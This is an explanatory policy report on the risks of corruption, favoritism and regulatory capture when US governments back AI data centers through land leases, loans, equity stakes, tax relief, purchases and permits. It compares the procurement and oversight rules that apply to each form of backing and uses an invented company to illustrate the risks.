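# Corruption and Capture Risks in Government-Backed AI Data Centers

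## How governments back AI data centers, and what can go wrong

An AI data center is a building, or a group of buildings, full of specialized computer chips that train and run artificial intelligence models. Private companies own most of the large ones, but governments now support many of these projects with land, loans, tax relief and other help. The support can be worth billions of dollars, and officials often have to choose the recipients quickly from a short list of companies. That exposes the projects to old problems of public works, such as bribery and favoritism. A newer worry is that some of the companies that benefit develop the most powerful AI models, which the same governments are supposed to keep safe.

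### What an AI data center is, and who pays for it

Epoch AI, a research group that tracks these sites through satellite images and permits, counts buildings as one AI data center if they stand near each other (roughly within 10 kilometers), share an owner or operator, and run AI hardware. One common rack of AI chips is a little over 2 meters tall, holds 72 Nvidia chips, and draws more than 100 kilowatts, about ten times as much as a rack in an ordinary data center, according to Epoch AI's *What you need to know about AI data centers*. The electricity turns into heat, so the buildings need elaborate liquid cooling.

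People in the industry usually measure a site by its power. "IT power" covers only the computers, and cooling and other overhead add 20 to 50%. As of late November 2026, the largest known site was Colossus 2 in Memphis, Tennessee, with 1,246 megawatts of IT power. A thousand megawatts, or one gigawatt, is roughly what a million American homes use. The 99 sites that Epoch covers have a combined capacity of 20.4 gigawatts, including overhead, compared with New York City's peak demand of about 11 gigawatts.

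Cost estimates for AI data centers vary considerably. Epoch AI's *Introducing the Frontier Data Centers Hub* (2025) gives a typical cost of $44 billion per gigawatt of IT power, including $30 billion for computing hardware. *How much does a GW of data center capacity actually cost* (2025) reports estimates per gigawatt of about $35 billion from the brokerage Bernstein and $50–60 billion from Nvidia. Epoch AI's *AI data centers updates* gives a projected cost of $31.2 billion for 824 megawatts at a site in Abilene, Texas.

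Most of this money buys equipment that ages fast. In a model by Epoch AI, a one-gigawatt site costs about $8.5 billion a year when construction and hardware costs are spread over the assets' useful lives, but $13 billion if the computing equipment lasts only three years. The buildings are also hard to convert to other uses. A failed data center may therefore be worth much less than it cost, so it matters a lot who has promised to cover the difference.

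The company whose name is on a data center project often does not own it. Epoch AI reports that OpenAI and Anthropic, two of the leading AI developers, own very little of the hardware they use. In Abilene, Crusoe built the site, Oracle leases it and owns the hardware, and OpenAI uses it. The landlord is a special purpose vehicle, a company that exists only to hold one project. Quinn Emanuel's *Emerging Litigation Risks in Financing AI Data Centers Boom* (2026) reports that the investment firm Blue Owl and the bank JPMorgan put about $13 billion into that vehicle, $10 billion of it as debt. Other companies, such as Amazon and Microsoft, own many of their buildings and servers outright.

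Ownership alone does not show who would bear a data center's losses, because guarantees can shift the risk. Meta owns only 20% of the vehicle behind its Hyperion data center in Louisiana, and the vehicle's roughly $27 billion of loans do not appear on Meta's balance sheet. But Meta has promised to compensate the investors by up to $28 billion if the site's value falls below a set level.

### The six forms of backing

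Governments can add their own support at any layer of this structure. The terms vary by deal, but they generally follow this pattern.

| Form of backing | What the public gives | What the public gets | Who loses if the project fails |
|---|---|---|---|
| Land | Use or ownership of a public site | Rent or a sale price, sometimes cleanup or new infrastructure | Investors lose what they built; the public may inherit an unfinished site |
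| Loans or guarantees | Cash, or a promise to repay a private lender | Interest or a fee | Taxpayers cover what the borrower and the collateral cannot |
| Shares | Cash or a grant in return for stock | Part of any profit, sometimes a vote | The public loses its stake, and lenders get paid first |
| Tax relief | Revenue it would otherwise collect | Hoped-for jobs and later taxes | The public loses the waived tax, unless a clawback makes the company repay it |
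| Purchases | Payment for computing or construction | The service or the building | The supplier, if the public pays on delivery; the public, if it pays in advance |
| Permissions | Legal approval, faster review or access to scarce power | Conditions on how the company builds or operates | Mostly investors, though neighbors may bear environmental costs |

The largest American example of government backing with land is in Piketon, Ohio, on the site of the Portsmouth uranium enrichment plant. The Department of Energy (2026) is leasing federal land there to an affiliate of SB Energy, part of the Japanese investment group SoftBank, for a planned 10-gigawatt data center campus. The US had already spent billions of dollars decontaminating the site, according to Reuters' *Japan's SoftBank and AEP strike public-private deal for Ohio natural gas power* (2026), and SB Energy has committed to pay for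 faster cleanup. OpenAI has signed a 20-year lease, but Nvidia seems to bear much of the financial risk. Deutscher (2026), in *OpenAI leases 10-gigawatt AI data center campus from SoftBank's SB Energy*, relays a report that Nvidia will cover SB Energy's losses, up to $105 billion, if OpenAI drops the lease and nobody else takes it. The public's exposure is therefore mainly the land, plus a cleanup schedule that now depends partly on SB Energy's payments.

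With a loan, the government's own money is at stake. In September 2026 the US Department of Defense was reportedly discussing a loan of about $5 billion to Fluidstack, a company that rents out AI computing. 凤凰网's *美国国防部拟向AI云计算公司Fluidstack提供50亿美元贷款* (2026), a Chinese report that cites *The Wall Street Journal*, says the money would strengthen the domestic supply chain for data centers, not build a new one. Public loans to other borrowers can also help data centers. Patteson's *Trump finalizes $3 billion loan to upgrade Texas grid* (2026) describes a $3.26 billion federal loan for about 100 transmission projects, which the administration tied to data center demand.

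The nearest precedent for the government taking shares comes from quantum computing. The US Commerce Department agreed in 2026 to give $2.013 billion in grants to IBM, GlobalFoundries and seven other companies in return for stock, according to SiliconANGLE's *US government could take stakes in major AI companies* (2026). That June, President Donald Trump confirmed that officials were considering stakes in the big AI developers too. In one version of the plan, OpenAI would donate the shares. The public would then risk no money, but the government would own part of a company it also oversees.

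Tax relief is the most common form of government support and the easiest to overlook, because the government doesn't pay anything out. Most US states exempt data center equipment from sales tax. If a one-gigawatt data center contains $30 billion of hardware, a 6% sales tax (an illustrative rate) would have raised as much as $1.8 billion, and the state forgoes a similar sum each time the owner replaces the chips.

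A defense ministry could back a data center by committing to buy ten years of computing time from it before it is built. If the ministry must pay whether or not it uses the computers, the contract works much like a loan guarantee, since lenders can count on the income.

Permissions include building permits, environmental approvals and the export licenses that allow a chipmaker to supply a data center abroad. They cost the treasury almost nothing but can be worth more to a company than a subsidy. Electricity is the scarce resource at Portsmouth. Gardizy, Ramkumar and Driebusch (2026) reported in *Nvidia in Talks With OpenAI to Guarantee $250 Billion Financing* that the US government controls the project's power, that Japan is funding the power supply under a trade deal, and that Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick was involved in deciding who would get the power.

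Governments can combine these forms of support. Some loans from the Defense Department office that was considering Fluidstack can come with shares or warrants, which are rights to buy shares later. The forms fall under different legal rules, so a company that would face open competition for a government purchase may face much less scrutiny over a lease or a tax exemption.

### Projects that governments fund, permit or only announce

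A president or minister may announce a project that has no public money in it. The best-known case is Stargate, a venture to build $500 billion of AI infrastructure for OpenAI in the US. Trump announced it at the White House in January 2025, on the first full day of his new term, alongside the heads of OpenAI and SoftBank and the founder of Oracle, Fortune (2025) reported. But none of the announced money was federal. The initial equity came from those three companies and MGX, an Abu Dhabi investment firm, according to OpenAI's *Announcing The Stargate Project*. SoftBank was also to borrow from outside lenders, Axios' *How is Stargate's $500B getting funded?* (2025) reported.

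The financing has since followed that pattern. By April 2026 Stargate had seven US sites with over 9 gigawatts of planned capacity, according to Epoch AI's *OpenAI Stargate* (2026). Oracle, which owns the hardware at most of them, sold $18 billion of bonds in one day in September 2025, and private lenders financed sites in Texas, Wisconsin and New Mexico. In November 2026 Oracle said it had all the funding it needed for its current round of investment, according to a Russian trade-press report, ServerNews' *Oracle насобирала деньги на расширение ИИ-инфраструктуры OpenAI* (2026).

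One simple way to tell these cases apart is by what the public would lose if construction stopped. With Stargate as announced, the federal government would lose some prestige. With a project that needs only a permit, the public would lose little money but might be left with a half-built site. With a federal loan, the public could lose the money it lent. The loss can also differ between levels of government, since a venture that receives no federal money may still cost a state a good deal of sales tax revenue.

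OpenAI and SoftBank are also central to Portsmouth, which is not one of the seven Stargate sites that Epoch listed. The federal government supplies the land and controls the power at Portsmouth, so it has far more to give away there than at those seven sites.

Still, an announcement has some value to the companies in it. A White House launch may help them attract lenders or get permits faster, and officials can trade that kind of favor like any other.

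### Corruption, conflict of interest and regulatory capture

Corruption, conflict of interest and regulatory capture are different problems, though the terms overlap in everyday speech. Corruption is the abuse of entrusted power for private gain, whether or not it is a crime. A conflict of interest is a private interest that could influence how an official performs a public duty, whether or not it does. Regulatory capture is the steering of regulation or enforcement toward the regulated industry's interests and away from the public's.

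Suppose that a state leases land to a company called Northlight for a $20 billion data center. (The company and the project are invented.)

Northlight pays into a public fund for roads near the site, and the official who manages the fund moves $300,000 of it into a personal account. This is corruption without a conflict of interest or regulatory capture, since the official has no stake in Northlight and no say over its lease, and no regulator has been lenient with anyone. A bribe from Northlight would involve both corruption and a conflict of interest, because the offer of money would give the official a private interest in the decision.

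Suppose instead that the road fund is intact, but the spouse of the official who scored the bids owns Northlight shares. Even if the official scored them honestly and a second team repeating the work gets the same result, the official had a conflict of interest. Ethics rules generally require officials to disclose such interests or step aside beforehand, because outsiders can see who owns shares but can't see why an official scored a bid the way they did.

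In a third version, the state's safety agency has no engineers who understand large AI systems, so it asks Northlight's staff to help draft its testing rule. They sincerely argue that most tests are unnecessary, the agency can't judge whether they are right, and the final rule exempts nearly everything that runs at the site. This is capture, but nobody has stolen anything or owns shares, and there may be no crime for a prosecutor to charge.

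### Why these projects are exposed

Very few companies can build or fill a site of this size. SpaceXAI, Amazon, Oracle, Meta and Microsoft each own one of the five largest sites by IT power. The reported contenders for the power at Portsmouth were OpenAI, Anthropic, Microsoft and Google. An official with four possible partners cannot rely on competition to reveal a fair price, and outside benchmarks do not help much when estimates for the same gigawatt range from $35 billion to $60 billion. Costs also change after a project is announced. Quartz (2026) reported that the figure for one Michigan campus had risen to more than double the original $7 billion, and that the developer's spokesperson did not respond to questions about it. In a publicly funded project, an increase that large could conceal an inflated contract, though the Michigan increase may well be innocent, since construction costs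 are rising across the industry.

Another risk is haste, which officials justify on national security grounds. The companies behind Stargate described it as a "strategic capability" that would protect America and its allies. The Energy Department presents Portsmouth as part of winning an "AI race" and writes in *Partnership Ensures Affordable Energy, Powers AI Future at Portsmouth Site* (2026) that the federal lease "helps fast-track development". Speed is valuable if a rival country is close behind, but it also gives officials a respectable reason to skip competitive selection or shorten a review, and outsiders can't easily tell whether that reason is genuine.

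AI data centers are nearly impossible to hide because their cooling equipment shows up in satellite images, but outsiders often cannot see who uses the computers or who owes what to whom. Meta described its $28 billion promise on the Hyperion data center only in footnotes to its annual report. In January 2026, four US senators asked regulators to investigate the AI industry's borrowing in what they called "complex and opaque debt markets". When a government lends to or buys from a project like Hyperion, auditors have to trace public money through several private layers.

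Finally, the officials who promote these projects often have oversight duties that affect the same companies. The Commerce Department administers export controls on AI chips, and its secretary was reportedly helping to choose who gets the power in Ohio. That is ordinary for a cabinet member and not evidence of wrongdoing, but a company that wants the power has a reason to stay on good terms with its regulator, and a department that wants the project to succeed has a reason to be lenient. The Energy Department has a similar double role on a smaller scale at Portsmouth, where its environmental office manages the cleanup of the old plant and also promotes the data center that needs the land.

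### The case for public backing

Supporters argue that governments own assets that AI companies need and that would otherwise sit idle. In the Department of Energy's *Energy Department Announces Partnership to Ensure Affordable Energy* (2026), Energy Secretary Chris Wright described the Ohio deal as using federal assets to add power, create jobs and win the AI race. Few others want a contaminated weapons-era site. Bill Fehrman, the head of the utility AEP, said such an investment would not be possible without the partnership between the administration and the companies. SB Energy has promised to pay for $4.2 billion of new transmission lines, so that local households do not have to, and to offer spare electricity to the grid. Supporters of public shareholding argue separately that if AI makes a few companies enormously rich, citizens should own part of the gain.

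The jobs claims deserve some caution. In March 2026 the Energy Department expected more than 10,000 construction jobs over four years and more than 2,000 permanent ones. By August, OpenAI (2026) was predicting 35,000 construction jobs over six years and 2,500 permanent ones. The project could cost more than $500 billion, or about $200 million per permanent job. Most of that money is private, so taxpayers are not paying that much per job. Still, the figure suggests that long-term employment is a minor part of the case for the project, and that the case has to rest mostly on power, tax revenue and national security.

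Government support is harder to justify if companies would have built the data centers anyway, and so far they have often been able to raise the money themselves. Large cloud companies issued over $100 billion of bonds in 2025, according to BIS's *Financing the AI infrastructure boom*, and investors placed about $10 billion of orders for a $3.2 billion bond that financed a single site in New York State. Electricity and usable land are harder to find, so the case for leases and faster permits looks better than the case for loans. That could change, since by one estimate the industry needs around $1.5 trillion of outside financing by 2028. If private lenders pull back, the case for public loans will get stronger, but that is also when those loans are most likely to go bad.

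## Which procurement and oversight rules apply to each form of backing

US law regulates federal purchases much more tightly than most other kinds of government help to companies. The criminal laws against bribery and against officials working on matters that affect their own finances apply to every kind of help, including contracts and leases. But the rules that require an agency to invite competing offers, explain its choice and respond to challenges from losing bidders apply mainly to procurement.

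### How the law protects an ordinary purchase

The Competition in Contracting Act of 1984 requires federal agencies to use "full and open competition", which means any qualified company can make an offer. The agency publishes what it needs and how it will judge the offers, and must then judge them that way. The details are in the Federal Acquisition Regulation (FAR), the government's rulebook for buying.

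There are seven exceptions. Under the U.S. Code's *Use of noncompetitive procedures*, which covers civilian agencies, an agency may skip full competition if:

- only one responsible source can meet the need
- the need is so urgent that delay would seriously injure the government
- the country has to keep a particular supplier or research capability going
- an international agreement dictates the source
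- another law authorizes the award
- publishing the need would compromise national security
- the agency head decides that the public interest requires it, and tells Congress 30 days before the award.

The defense version, in the U.S. Code's *Use of procedures other than competitive procedures*, is nearly the same.

Officials could try several of these exceptions for an AI data center. It would be hard to argue that only one company could do the job when at least four reportedly wanted the power at Portsmouth. Urgency looks more promising, given the talk of a race. However, an urgent award generally can't last more than a year, according to a summary of the statute by the legal-data site PolicyRisk. A data center takes longer than that to build. Agencies also may not claim urgency if their own poor planning caused it, and defense agencies that cite urgency or national security must still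 seek offers from as many sources as practical. The public-interest exception is the most flexible of the seven, and a determined administration would probably use it, but it requires advance notice to Congress.

An agency that makes a sole-source award normally has to justify it in writing. It must name the exception to competition it is using, show that the price is fair and list other companies that expressed interest. It must post the justification within 14 days after the award, or 30 days if the purchase was urgent, so the public usually learns the reasons only after the contract is in place.

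Before a contract is awarded, the Procurement Integrity Act bars officials from revealing a company's confidential bid or the agency's own scoring, and bars companies from obtaining either. If a bidder contacts an official working on the purchase about a job, the official must report it and then either turn the job down or stop working on the purchase. The Act also limits some officials' later employment. Its definition of procurement covers only competitive purchases, so most of the Act does not apply to sole-source awards.

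Contractors can have conflicts of interest too. An AI developer that helps an agency write the technical requirements for a computing cluster, then bids to supply it, could write requirements that only its own product meets. Under the FAR, contracting officers must prevent this, usually by barring the company from the later contract. They must also look for companies that would have to evaluate their own products, or that have seen rivals' confidential data through earlier government work. A senior official can waive these rules in writing if the government's interest requires it. Agencies may need waivers often because so few companies can build at this scale.

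A company that thinks it lost unfairly can file a bid protest. Most protests go to the Government Accountability Office (GAO), the audit agency that works for Congress. If the company files soon enough after the award, work on the contract normally stops until GAO decides, which it must do within 100 days. In fiscal year 2025, GAO ruled on the merits of 380 cases and upheld 53 of them, or 14% (GAO, 2025). But protesters got some relief in 52% of cases, mostly because agencies changed course before GAO ruled. Agencies don't have to give their reasons for changing course, so the 52% figure doesn't show that half the contracts were improper.

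GAO's decisions are recommendations, and agencies nearly always follow them. The one exception that year was an Air Force purchase of satellite terminals. The Air Force told bidders that their terminals must already be certified when they submitted their offers. ATP offered certified terminals for $300 million, but the Air Force chose a $180 million offer from iGov, whose terminals would need to be recertified after changes. GAO upheld ATP's protest because ATP would have offered a different and more capable terminal if it had known the rule the Air Force actually applied. The Air Force refused to reopen the competition, citing delay and national security. GAO could only ask Congress to pass a bill repaying ATP's cost of preparing its offer. The outcome may well have been fine for taxpayers, since iGov's offer was $120 million lower, but nobody knows what a fair competition would have produced.

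The US Court of Federal Claims also hears protests, and its orders are binding. Both forums act only when someone complains. Companies that want future data center deals may prefer not to protest, and they cannot protest a bribe they don't know about. The 2026 defense law also makes protesting riskier by imposing financial penalties on some companies that lose, as three lawyers at Covington & Burling explain in Washington Technology's *Bid protest system working as intended, GAO data shows* (2025). They see no wave of frivolous protests that would justify the penalties.

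The False Claims Act covers fraud that surfaces after the award. Anyone who knowingly makes a false claim for federal money owes the government three times its loss, plus penalties. Private citizens can sue on the government's behalf and keep part of the recovery, so an engineer who knows that a company faked its test results has a strong reason to come forward. *Navigating Enforcement Risks Facing Data Centers* (Nichols, Kotlarsky and Blumberg, 2025) warns that promises about reliability and security could expose data center companies to such suits. It cites an October 2024 criminal case in which prosecutors accused a data center company's chief executive of deceiving a federal agency about a facility's reliability rating.

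### The 2025–2026 rewrite of the purchasing rules

In 2025 the Trump administration began rewriting the entire FAR. The president's order told officials to keep only provisions required by statute or needed for sound purchasing. The FAR Council first issued replacement text as temporary "deviations", and agencies had 30 days to adopt each one, the National Law Review reports. *FAR Council Begins Rulemaking to Implement FAR Overhaul*, a June 2026 alert from the law firm Wiley, counts four formally proposed rules out of a planned twelve. The public had until July 23 to comment, according to the SBA Office of Advocacy (2026), by which time agencies had been working under the new text for months.

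The government argues that the old rulebook was slow and discouraged companies from bidding. Kevin Rhodes, the White House's head of procurement policy, said that purchasing "should not be measured by how well people navigate paperwork". For example, OMB (2026), the White House budget office, says a one-page tip sheet replaces five pages of rules on written purchasing plans, and agencies may sometimes plan orally. When officials cancel a contract, they now decide case by case whether to bring in auditors on settlements above $2 million, instead of having to do so every time. OMB says this is saving months on low-risk settlements. The council would have to review its rules at least every four years.

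Some of this seems sensible. A simpler rulebook could bring in new bidders, which would help a lot in a market this concentrated. The Competition in Contracting Act, the Procurement Integrity Act and the False Claims Act also remain in force, since only Congress can repeal them.

The proposal is likely to leave less evidence of how officials made purchasing decisions. It moves many "how-to" rules out of regulation and into guidance, according to PolicyRisk's *Revolutionary Overhaul Part Deux Hits Federal Buying* (2026). A losing bidder can protest when an agency breaks a regulation, but will usually have a weaker case if the agency only ignored guidance. And if a purchasing plan was oral, an auditor who asks two years later why the agency wanted exactly what one company sells may find no written explanation. The reduction in paperwork may justify these drawbacks for routine purchases, but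 less so for a contract worth billions of dollars, where a few months of paperwork cost little compared with the project.

### What replaces these rules for other forms of backing

The Competition in Contracting Act covers agency purchases, so it generally doesn't apply when an agency leases land to a company. GAO won't usually hear a protest unless the deal also gets the agency goods or services. The rules come instead from the law that authorizes the lease, so the same data center could face quite different checks on different federal sites. The military's main leasing law generally requires competition for leases longer than a year, and rent of at least fair market value. A law for surplus Energy Department sites lets the department accept less than market rent and doesn't require competition. A company that doesn't get the lease can sue in an ordinary federal court, but it would have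 to show that the agency broke the leasing law or acted arbitrarily, and judges tend to defer to agencies on such questions.

The False Claims Act may apply to some leases. Nichols and colleagues think building on public land could be enough to support a claim, which is a broad reading of the Act. The argument is strongest if the company lies to avoid rent it owes.

Federal loans go through a financial test instead of a competition. The Federal Credit Reform Act of 1990 requires an agency to estimate what a loan will cost over its whole life, including likely defaults, and Congress must have provided money for that cost before the agency lends. If officials expect to lose 10% of a $5 billion loan, for example, they need $500 million in their budget. This helps expose hidden subsidies, but the people making the forecast may want the loan to go ahead. AI hardware may lose most of its value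 in a few years, so an optimistic guess about resale prices could understate the cost of a risky loan.

Loan programs usually judge each applicant on its own merits, so there may be no losing bidder to complain, but fraud law still applies. In one case that Nichols and colleagues describe, a private citizen used the False Claims Act to sue the investment firm Siguler Guff, alleging that it obtained a $150 million federal loan by misrepresenting its compliance with anti-bribery laws. A judge dismissed the suit in July 2024, so the case shows how people can try to use the Act against a borrower but does not establish that the firm committed fraud.

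Government shareholding is the least regulated form of backing. No general US law governs how an agency chooses companies to invest in, what price it pays, how it votes the shares or when it sells them. The main check is that agencies may spend money only for purposes Congress has approved. If an agency takes shares in return for a grant, as the Commerce Department did with the quantum computing companies, the grant program's rules also apply. Securities law requires companies listed on a stock exchange to disclose major deals, but private companies can disclose much less.

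Often, no official chooses which companies receive tax relief. A legislature writes an exemption, and every company that qualifies gets it. Officials therefore cannot favor one applicant, but the total cost has no limit. The risk is then in the drafting, when a company may lobby for a definition that fits its own project. By contrast, an official who negotiates a tax deal with a single company can favor it directly. Accounting standards call for state and local governments to report revenue lost to these individual agreements, but not revenue lost to general exemptions. The federal False Claims Act excludes federal tax claims, while New York's version covers tax fraud, a feature Nichols and colleagues describe as unique among the states.

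"Other transaction" agreements are the hardest case because they can look much like purchases. Congress defined them mostly by exclusion, as agreements other than procurement contracts, grants or cooperative agreements. NASA got the power to sign them in 1958, and the Defense Department now uses them to develop prototypes with companies that avoid ordinary contracts. The FAR does not apply, but defense officials must use competition as far as practicable, get senior approval for large deals and follow the Procurement Integrity Act. If they choose a company competitively and its prototype succeeds, they can give it a much larger production contract with no new competition. An agency could treat one secure AI computing hall as the prototype and a whole campus as the follow-on.

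Rivals can challenge other transaction agreements only on narrow grounds. Bradley's *GAO Clarifies Scope of its Jurisdiction Over OTA Protests* (2021) explains that GAO believes these agreements "are not procurement contracts", so it generally hears only complaints that an agency should not be using them. A company must normally complain before the award. GAO dismissed MD Helicopters' objection to how the Army had scored its proposal, according to Miles & Stockbridge's *GAO Issues Its Latest Decision Involving Protests of Other Transaction Agreements*. Morrison Foerster (2024) reported that a May 2024 decision then cast doubt on what had seemed a clear rule against protests after the award.

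The Court of Federal Claims has been more willing to hear protests over defense agreements, but not consistently. In February 2025 it ruled in a case brought by Raytheon that it can hear at least some of them, according to Pillsbury. *Measuring The Scope Of COFC's Telesto Bid Protest Ruling* (Prairie and Clark, 2025) explains that another decision that June took a narrower view, which depended on when the agency had committed itself to buying something. A company that loses a data center deal made through such an agreement may spend the first months of its protest arguing about whether any court can hear it.

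Export licenses are the form of backing least like procurement, because the government neither pays for anything nor hands over property. The Commerce Department decides on applications to ship controlled AI chips abroad, and the departments of State, Defense and Energy can review them. The law forbids charging a fee for an application. It also keeps applications confidential and exempts licensing from the statute that companies normally use to challenge agency decisions in court, so a rival who suspects favoritism can neither see the file nor easily sue. These restrictions are defensible, since an application may reveal trade secrets and what the government knows about a foreign buyer. The chair or senior minority member of a relevant congressional committee can request the confidential information. Lying to get a license is a crime, but the False Claims Act generally won't apply, because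 the company isn't asking for federal money.

| Form of backing | Must the agency seek competing offers? | Can a rival protest to GAO? | Does the False Claims Act apply? | Other main safeguards |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary purchase | Yes, with seven exceptions | Yes | Yes | Limits on leaks and on contractors' conflicts of interest |
| Lease of federal land | Depends on the leasing law | Generally no | Sometimes, for example if the company hides rent it owes | Rent rules, environmental review |
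| Loan or guarantee | Usually no | Generally no | Yes | Estimate of losses, repayment tests, collateral |
| Equity stake | No general rule | Generally no | Yes, if the company lies to get federal money | Congress's control of funds, securities law |
| Tax relief | No | No | Not for federal taxes | Tax audits, some public reporting, clawbacks |
| "Other transaction" agreement | As far as practicable, for defense prototypes | Rarely | Yes | Senior approval, Procurement Integrity Act for defense prototypes |
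| Export license | No | No | Generally no | Review by several departments, criminal penalties for lying |

### What watchdogs can compel

Inspectors general and GAO can examine nearly all these forms of federal backing. They matter most where no losing bidder can protest.

An inspector general works inside one agency, audits its programs and investigates suspected fraud. Federal law provides for more than 70 of them, and the president appoints 36 with the Senate's approval, according to the Center on Budget and Policy Priorities' *Trump Administration’s Undercutting of Oversight Hurts Taxpayers and Beneficiaries*. They have a right to see their agency's records and can subpoena documents from private companies, but most cannot force a private citizen to testify. Inspectors general can't cancel a deal, punish an official or prosecute anyone, so they recommend changes to the agency and refer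 suspected crimes to the Justice Department.

GAO can similarly demand records from agencies and go to court if they refuse, but agencies are free to reject its advice. For example, the budget office had set five requirements for the government's own data centers, including security and energy use. GAO's *Federal Data Centers*, published in November 2026, found that none of the 21 agencies with data centers had fully met all the requirements that applied to it. The law behind the requirements had already expired on October 1, and GAO could only recommend that Congress renew or replace it.

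Congress can compel much more, if a majority wants to. Its committees can subpoena officials and companies for documents and testimony, though the majority party normally controls subpoenas. Congress as a whole can cut off funds or change the law. If an official ignores a subpoena, a chamber can vote to hold the official in contempt, but the Justice Department, which answers to the president, then decides whether to prosecute. Individual members can only request information, so the letter that four senators sent in January 2026 about AI companies' borrowing was not binding.

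### The 2025 dismissals of inspectors general

On January 24, 2025, President Trump dismissed 17 inspectors general. A two-sentence email gave "changing priorities" as the reason, according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Storch v. Hegseth*. Congress had tried to prevent such abrupt removals with a 2022 amendment that requires the president to give it 30 days' notice and "detailed and case-specific reasons", as Law & Crime reports. Eight of the dismissed officials sued, including the Defense Department's inspector general.

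In September 2025 Judge Ana Reyes wrote that it was "obvious" that Trump had broken the law, but she refused to reinstate the fired inspectors general. She found no irreparable harm because Trump could send the notice and remove them again 30 days later. The White House had called the officials "rogue, partisan bureaucrats", according to Government Executive's *Fired watchdogs can’t be reinstated despite Trump’s ‘obvious’ law breaking, court decides* (2025), and its lawyers argued that the limits on removal were unconstitutional. Eric Soskin, a former inspector general of the Transportation Department, supported them in *Brief of Amicus Curiae Hon. Eric J. Soskin* (2025), which argued that the Constitution lets the president remove such officials at will, with narrow exceptions that did not apply.

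The Supreme Court has since moved toward that view. On June 29, 2026, it ruled 6–3 in *Trump v. Slaughter* that Congress cannot stop the president from removing members of the Federal Trade Commission at will. The ruling left open the status of several other kinds of official, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Trump v. Slaughter and the Future of For-Cause Removal Protections* (2026). The ruling does not clearly settle the inspectors' case, because the 2022 amendment doesn't limit the president's reasons for a removal and only requires the president to explain them and wait. In July 2026 Judge Reyes told both sides to prepare to ask for a final judgment. Even if the inspectors win, current law would give their successors little protection beyond a month's warning.

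Trump continued to dismiss inspectors general after that first week. By January 2026 he had removed 22, and more than half of the posts were vacant, according to the Partnership for Public Service, a nonprofit that studies the federal workforce. Some replacements have had close ties to the officials they oversee. The new inspector general at the Department of Veterans Affairs had been a senior adviser to its secretary, which Democrats criticized.

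It is harder to say how much oversight the country has lost. Partnership for Public Service's *Oversight diminished* (2026) compared inspectors' output in the six months to March 2026 with the average for 2020–2024. At the average Cabinet department, they issued 15% fewer audit reports and 25% fewer investigative reports, and had 19% fewer staff than in December 2024. But a government shutdown closed many offices for 43 days, almost a quarter of those six months, which could explain much of the drop. Differences between departments are stronger evidence that oversight has declined. The three offices that lost the most staff, at Treasury, Education, and Housing and Urban Development, also had the steepest falls in investigative reports, between 54% and 59%, which a shutdown alone would not obviously produce. However, none of these three departments is a leading backer of AI data centers, and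 the averages may not apply to the Energy, Commerce or Defense departments.

### One project in three legal forms

To see how much the legal form matters, suppose the Energy Department wants a $44 billion, one-gigawatt data center, and an official there wants the fictional company Northlight to get the deal.

If the department buys the data center, procurement rules make it hard for the official to favor Northlight. The department must publish its requirements and compare offers, or justify a sole-source award in writing. It also can't promise money that Congress has not yet provided. An official who shows Northlight a rival's bid commits a crime under the Procurement Integrity Act. If Northlight wins, the rival can file a protest, which may stop the work for up to 100 days. If Northlight lies about its costs and overcharges by $300 million, it could owe $900 million under the False Claims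 Act, which also gives employees who know about the lie a reason to report it.

Now suppose Northlight pays for the building itself and leases the land. The department might accept $10 million a year for a site worth $40 million a year, which would cost the public $900 million over 30 years. On a surplus Energy Department site, this could be legal if the official can describe it as good for national security or the public interest. The rival can't protest to GAO and would have a hard time winning a lawsuit. An inspector general could still investigate, and Congress could ask questions. Lighter rules make some sense here, since Northlight's investors are risking the $44 billion. But the most valuable part of the deal may be access to scarce electricity, and leasing laws mostly cover land.

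In the third version, the department pays $4.4 billion for 10% of Northlight. If a careful appraiser would have valued Northlight at $33 billion instead of $44 billion, the department has overpaid by $1.1 billion. Congress must have approved money for the purpose, but the department may not have to consider any other company, and no rival can challenge the price at GAO. If Northlight falsified its accounts, the government can sue for fraud. If the accounts were honest and the official agreed to a generous price, there is no fraud, and the loss may not become clear until the government sells the shares years later.

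Northlight might also donate the shares, as in one version of the OpenAI plan. The government would need legal authority to accept them, but there would be no spending for Congress to refuse or purchase price for an auditor to question. If Northlight expected a permit or easier safety rules in return, investigators would need to examine that later decision, which a different agency might make.

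## What US federal and local deals provide

When the law lets officials choose a company and set a price, the deal itself has to protect the public. Recent US deals differ a lot in how well they do this. The Energy Department held an open competition for a large site in South Carolina, while the government acquired almost a tenth of the chipmaker Intel after less than two weeks of private talks.

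### Federal land

Trump's *Executive Order 14318* (July 2025) is the main federal policy for supporting AI data centers. It covers sites that need more than 100 megawatts of new power for AI, along with the power plants, chips and other equipment they depend on. A project qualifies if its lead backer commits at least $500 million, it adds more than 100 megawatts of demand, or it protects national security. The secretaries of Defense, Interior, Commerce and Energy can also designate other data center projects, and the order sets no criteria for doing so.

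The order requires the Commerce Department to start an initiative to support these projects financially. Support can include loans, loan guarantees, grants, tax incentives and offtake agreements, which are advance commitments to buy a project's output. The order provides no funding, so officials have to find it in existing programs or ask Congress for it.

The order also makes environmental reviews less likely. Federal agencies normally study the environmental effects of a major action before they take it, but they must now presume that financial help worth less than half of a project's cost isn't a major action. An agency could in principle put almost $22 billion into a $44 billion data center without such a study, although a federal permit or lease for the project might still require one.

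The order sets different rules for land on military bases than for other federal sites. The Defense Department is supposed to lease base land "competitively". The Interior and Energy departments must follow existing law, consult industry, and consult the Commerce Department about which companies should get the sites. This gives Commerce, which also licenses exports of AI chips, a say in who builds on federal land. A company that loses out can't sue under the order, because it creates no legally enforceable rights.

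The Energy Department decided to hold competitions anyway. From 16 possible sites, it picked Idaho National Laboratory, Oak Ridge in Tennessee, Paducah in Kentucky and the Savannah River Site in South Carolina. In September 2025, it asked for proposals at all of these except Paducah. Developers would have to build, run and eventually decommission the data centers, and arrange their own grid connections, according to Nuclear News' *DOE, NNSA open process to select energy suppliers for AI data centers* (2025). The announced criteria included technological readiness, financial viability and plans for getting permits, but not rent. Leaving out rent fits a policy that puts speed first, but it makes it harder for outsiders to tell whether the public is getting a good price.

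Savannah River has gone furthest. The National Nuclear Security Administration (NNSA), the Energy Department agency responsible for nuclear weapons, offered ten tracts there totaling 3,103 acres. Proposals were due on December 5, and the agency would not say when it expected to choose, according to Exchange Monitor's *RadWaste & Materials Monitor Vol. 19 No. 04*. On July 20, 2026, NNSA selected Amentum, an engineering company that does much of its work for the government, to negotiate a lease (NNSA 2026). The plan is for a one-gigawatt data center with about two gigawatts of its own power, from natural gas at first and nuclear reactors later.

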